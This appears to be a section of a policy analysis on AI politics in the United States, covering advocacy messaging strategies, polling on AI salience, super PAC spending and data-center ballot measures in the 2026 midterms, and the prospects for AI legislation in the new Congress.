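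Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected the next opening for AI legislation to come after an election, because politicians gain by leaving an issue unresolved during a campaign. He argued that once the new Congress is sworn in, few members will want to have done nothing about AI, and that the opening will last until candidates start positioning themselves for the presidential primaries in late 2027. He advised attaching safety measures to subjects that legislators already care about, because negotiators would probably drop a separate section on advanced AI. For example, a child-safety bill could require companies to test models for deception and flattery, instead of requiring only age checks.

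Leicht doesn't think the low figure on Gallup's question proves that AI has low salience. He expects people to express their worries about AI as worries about jobs, inequality or the power of technology companies, all of which score higher. He also expects Congress to take notice of polls showing that voters want legislation. Majority support therefore still matters in his plan, because it gives legislators a reason to act once they are looking for something to pass.

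Advocates can reply that it is risky to wait for events to draw public attention. If the first serious accident can't be undone, that attention will come too late. Even after a useful scare, attention fades, and a legislature under pressure to act can satisfy the public with a weak bill unless organised voters can tell that it is weak. Leicht concedes part of this, since he worries that a law passed in his window would reflect the wish to act more than the quality of any proposal. A prepared bill and an organised constituency make up for each other's weaknesses, so this strategy is a better argument for doing both than for giving up on the public.

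### Campaigning on concrete harms

A third group of strategists would mobilise the public but stop leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which AI messages people thought would move them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI.

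An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent, and then those about weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth.

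The ranking is useful to a campaign deciding what to put on a leaflet, but the test can't show that any of the messages would get people to act. One message has to come first in a forced choice, even if none is persuasive, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone signed or wrote anything afterwards. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist accounted for much of the low score for mental health. The biggest problem is that people in the team's focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore worry workers without making AI an issue they vote on.

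Search data gave the team another reason to prefer concrete harms. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the first international summit on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that searches are volatile and don't necessarily lead to lasting pressure on politicians.

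The largest doubt is whether a campaign about jobs or children would lead to laws on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could, because testing before release, independent audits and liability rules would also help with more serious dangers. They cite environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one agenda. But they accept that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without making the government better able to oversee advanced AI.

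Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, thinks a popular case against AI will probably attach itself to whatever already dominates politics. Groups concerned with jobs or the environment would win most disputes over a bill's details because they have more supporters than groups concerned with catastrophe. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents protesting against a data center and researchers studying superhuman machines.

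Some advocates are more hopeful about such a coalition. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people who fear a tiny elite amassing wealth and power want many of the same policies as people who fear extinction. Others would rather keep warning directly about extinction. They can point out that a message may score badly because it is unfamiliar, and that voters who have never heard of a risk will not ask for a law against it.

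How well the indirect route works will depend on the bill. A child-safety law that makes companies submit their models to outside testers creates an institution that could later test for more dangerous abilities, while a law that only requires age checks or funds retraining does not. A campaign on jobs or children would therefore still need people who understand catastrophic risk to be involved when legislators write the details.

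## Evidence on whether worry about AI moves votes and laws

Advocates predict that AI will matter more to voters as its effects grow, while sceptics predict that voters will keep choosing candidates for other reasons and that politicians will notice. The midterms of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, were the first national test of these predictions. Candidates campaigned on AI, towns voted on data centers, and rival super PACs spent heavily. Super PACs are US campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

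### Has salience risen?

The salience of AI has risen, though from a low level. In 2026, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters. AI came 29th, but its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue.

The change has hardly shown up in answers to open-ended questions. Gallup's technology category was still at 1% in September. Pew Research Center asked an open-ended question in July 2026, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4% of people. A rise from almost nothing to 3% would not appear in that list, so Pew's result shows that fewer than 4% of people named AI, but not whether that share is growing.

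Concern has not risen along with salience. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023. If Blue Rose's ranking is right, about as many people worry as before, but the issue matters more to them. Advocates expected this when they described the public's caution as latent opinion that events could activate. So far salience has risen as they expected, but it is still low, as sceptics say.

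### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

The morning after the 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026) reported in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped fuel Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also credited the victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

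These accounts are compatible, since an issue can add to a party's margin without being the reason it won. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) took a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, arguing that AI touched on issues that did determine votes, such as the economy and corruption. Gardner (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguished AI's role in the election from the election's effect on AI policy in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. The distinction is useful because the new Congress could transform AI policy even if hardly anyone based their vote on AI.

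The 56% figure from NBC News's exit poll seems to show that worry about AI has a large effect on votes. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a notice from a privacy group, relays the headline "56% Cite AI in Vote" without giving the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The figure therefore mixes local grievances with worry about AI, as Gallup's data-center question does. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same result as being about "AI data centers". If that description is accurate, the poll did not measure worry about AI in general.

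Voters also rated most other issues as important. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement. With the figure for AI and data centers, these percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

The wording of the question made a large difference too. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much a candidate's stance on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether candidates' stances had made any difference to them, and followed up only with those who said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer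 the lower number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap good evidence that the direct question inflates the share of voters who report an influence.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll (from Lundry) | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC exit poll (from Lundry) | AI and data centers were a crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll (from Lundry) | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
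| TrueDot.ai (from Lundry) | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC, October (from Reason) | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |

Even 3% of voters can matter in a close race. If all of them opposed data centers and half switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of it, the margin would move by 3 points. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points.

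Most opponents of data centers do not seem to have switched parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed having one built nearby voted for Democrats. But 62% of Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. This fits Leeper and Robison's experiment, in which sharing a party with a candidate mattered far more than most issues.

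### Why wins by pro-regulation candidates are weak evidence

The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and it lost many in 2026. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, found that 60% disapproved of President Trump's performance and that Democrats led the House vote by 53% to 44%. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue.

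A swing that large carries candidates into office whatever they think about AI. Suppose a Republican won a district by 4 points last time, and the whole country then moves 8 points towards the Democrats. The Democrat now wins by 4 without gaining any votes because of AI. If the Democrat also favoured regulating AI, a campaign group can count the seat as one of its victories.

The rival AI super PACs help separate the effects of party and policy, because they supported candidates of both parties. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sets out their records. The Public First network favours binding rules for AI companies, and its largest named backer is the AI company Anthropic. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, but its Republicans mostly lost. The Leading the Future network wants a single federal law to override state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president,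 Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It backed a Republican in each of the three competitive races that Gage lists for it, and lost all three.

The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. Across all these races, a candidate's party predicts the result better than which network paid for the advertisements.

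Win rates can mislead in the other direction too. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed only winners in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates over their records on AI or their support from the industry. Gage counts 11 targets and 11 defeats, but both groups targeted Husted, so ten people lost. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so a swing to the Democrats doesn't explain his defeat, but a single race can't show that AI was the cause.

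A fairer test would compare Democrats with other Democrats. Reason cites one such analysis, posted on X, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaigns in difficult seats may have been more likely to try the message, which would produce the same pattern. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats had trouble standing out. The message could still have had some effect under either explanation, but neither is evidence that it did. The sceptics have the better case. Anger about data centers may have widened some Democratic margins, but the party would very probably have won Congress without it.

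### Do politicians act anyway?

Politicians had already refused the AI industry a large favour when few voters considered AI a high priority. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Senators also had reasons to remove it that were unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as protecting states' powers and state laws on child safety. Removing the moratorium left states free to regulate but placed no new duty on any AI company.

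The vote still counts against the view that business always gets its way on low-salience issues. Governors and state attorneys general had lobbied against the moratorium, so the industry faced organised opponents with access to senators. The episode was therefore at least as much a success for insider lobbying as for public opinion. In a similar case, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans.

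In an April 2026 survey, only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI among voters' top three issues. Legislators were nevertheless working on AI regulation by the autumn. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of Democratic proposals in the weeks before the election. It also reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue.

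Candidates found it convenient to attack technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on "tech accountability", which cost an estimated $60 million. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned the big technology companies. The group argues that campaigns test a message before paying to broadcast it, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked.

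Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of technology companies, and its count is broad enough to include an advertisement attacking a Nebraska senator for tax breaks to Meta. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Campaigns of the same party also share consultants and polling, so the 136 races are not independent tests. The increase from two to 136 is too big to dismiss, but it shows that Democrats thought voters disliked technology companies, not that voters wanted safer AI.

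The AI-focused super PACs tied to Public First and Leading the Future spent over $50 million on nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, according to Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by all AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, $44.4 million of it from groups that favour safety rules.

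This choice makes sense for a super PAC, which wants winners to feel indebted to it and incumbents to worry about becoming its next target. It can achieve both by advertising on whatever moves votes in the district. Public First had good reason to hope that AI would move votes, and enough money to find out. Its advertisements mostly dealt with other subjects, which is some of the best evidence for the sceptics. The strategy resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, but with a large advertising budget.

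The Leading the Future network began with more than $100 million, but it reported no new donations in the quarter before the election (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. After its defeats, Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and looked ahead to 2028.

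Politicians will act on what they believe happened in November, which may go beyond the evidence. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less, even though the national swing probably explains most of those groups' defeats. He predicts that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The bill would still need Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

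Politicians have already acted on AI before it has become a leading issue, which supports advocates who say they will. So far, there is much less evidence that they act because they fear losing votes.

### Which worry became a priority?

Voters acted most clearly against data centers. Published counts of local ballot measures differ, but opponents of data centers won nearly all of them in every count. Lundry's tracker shows them winning 46 of 47 measures in ten states. Gage counts 40 of 41, as does Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. Reason, writing the day after the election, counts 39 of 41. Hashim says "over 30" measures restricting data centers passed.

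Hashim's lower number probably reflects how the ballots were worded. In 13 of Lundry's 47 measures, a "yes" would have allowed a data center, and voters rejected all 13. In the other 34, a "yes" meant a restriction, and 33 passed. So opponents won 46 votes but passed only 33 measures. The difference between 41 and 47 is harder to explain, but it may come from borderline cases, since nine of Lundry's measures didn't mention data centers on the ballot and four were separate rezonings in one town, Wilmington, Ohio.

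The restrictive side won 73% of about 260,000 votes. Those voters were a tiny, non-random part of the national electorate. In Wilmington, residents had collected signatures to force the vote, which people do where opposition is already strong. Support for restrictions was also highest when the question was concrete. It averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether residents wanted data centers in their area, but 51% on procedural rules that did not mention data centers. The restrictive side's one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, was on such a rule.

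Most of this opposition was about local costs. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People who feared what the computers might do would have little reason to object more to those in their own town.

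PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also had tough positions on data centers in their platforms. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt new approvals.

Catastrophic risk played a much smaller part. The most prominent candidate to raise it was probably Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race and wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability. Tech Oversight mentions advertisements warning of AI's dangers as only one of several newer themes, along with protecting children and the use of AI to deny health coverage.

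In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. According to Reason in November, the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A poll found 68% support for the bill, but it has not become law. After the election, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. Legislators who take catastrophic risk seriously can cite favourable polls, while opponents of data centers have election results in dozens of towns.

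This is close to what Leicht predicted when he warned that the popular case against AI would become tied to whatever issue already dominated politics, which in 2026 was the cost of living. Such opposition may still slow AI down. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-center capacity. Supporters of a pause might welcome the delay, but a town that bans a data center sets no safety conditions on the models that would have run there, and the developer can look for land in another state or abroad.
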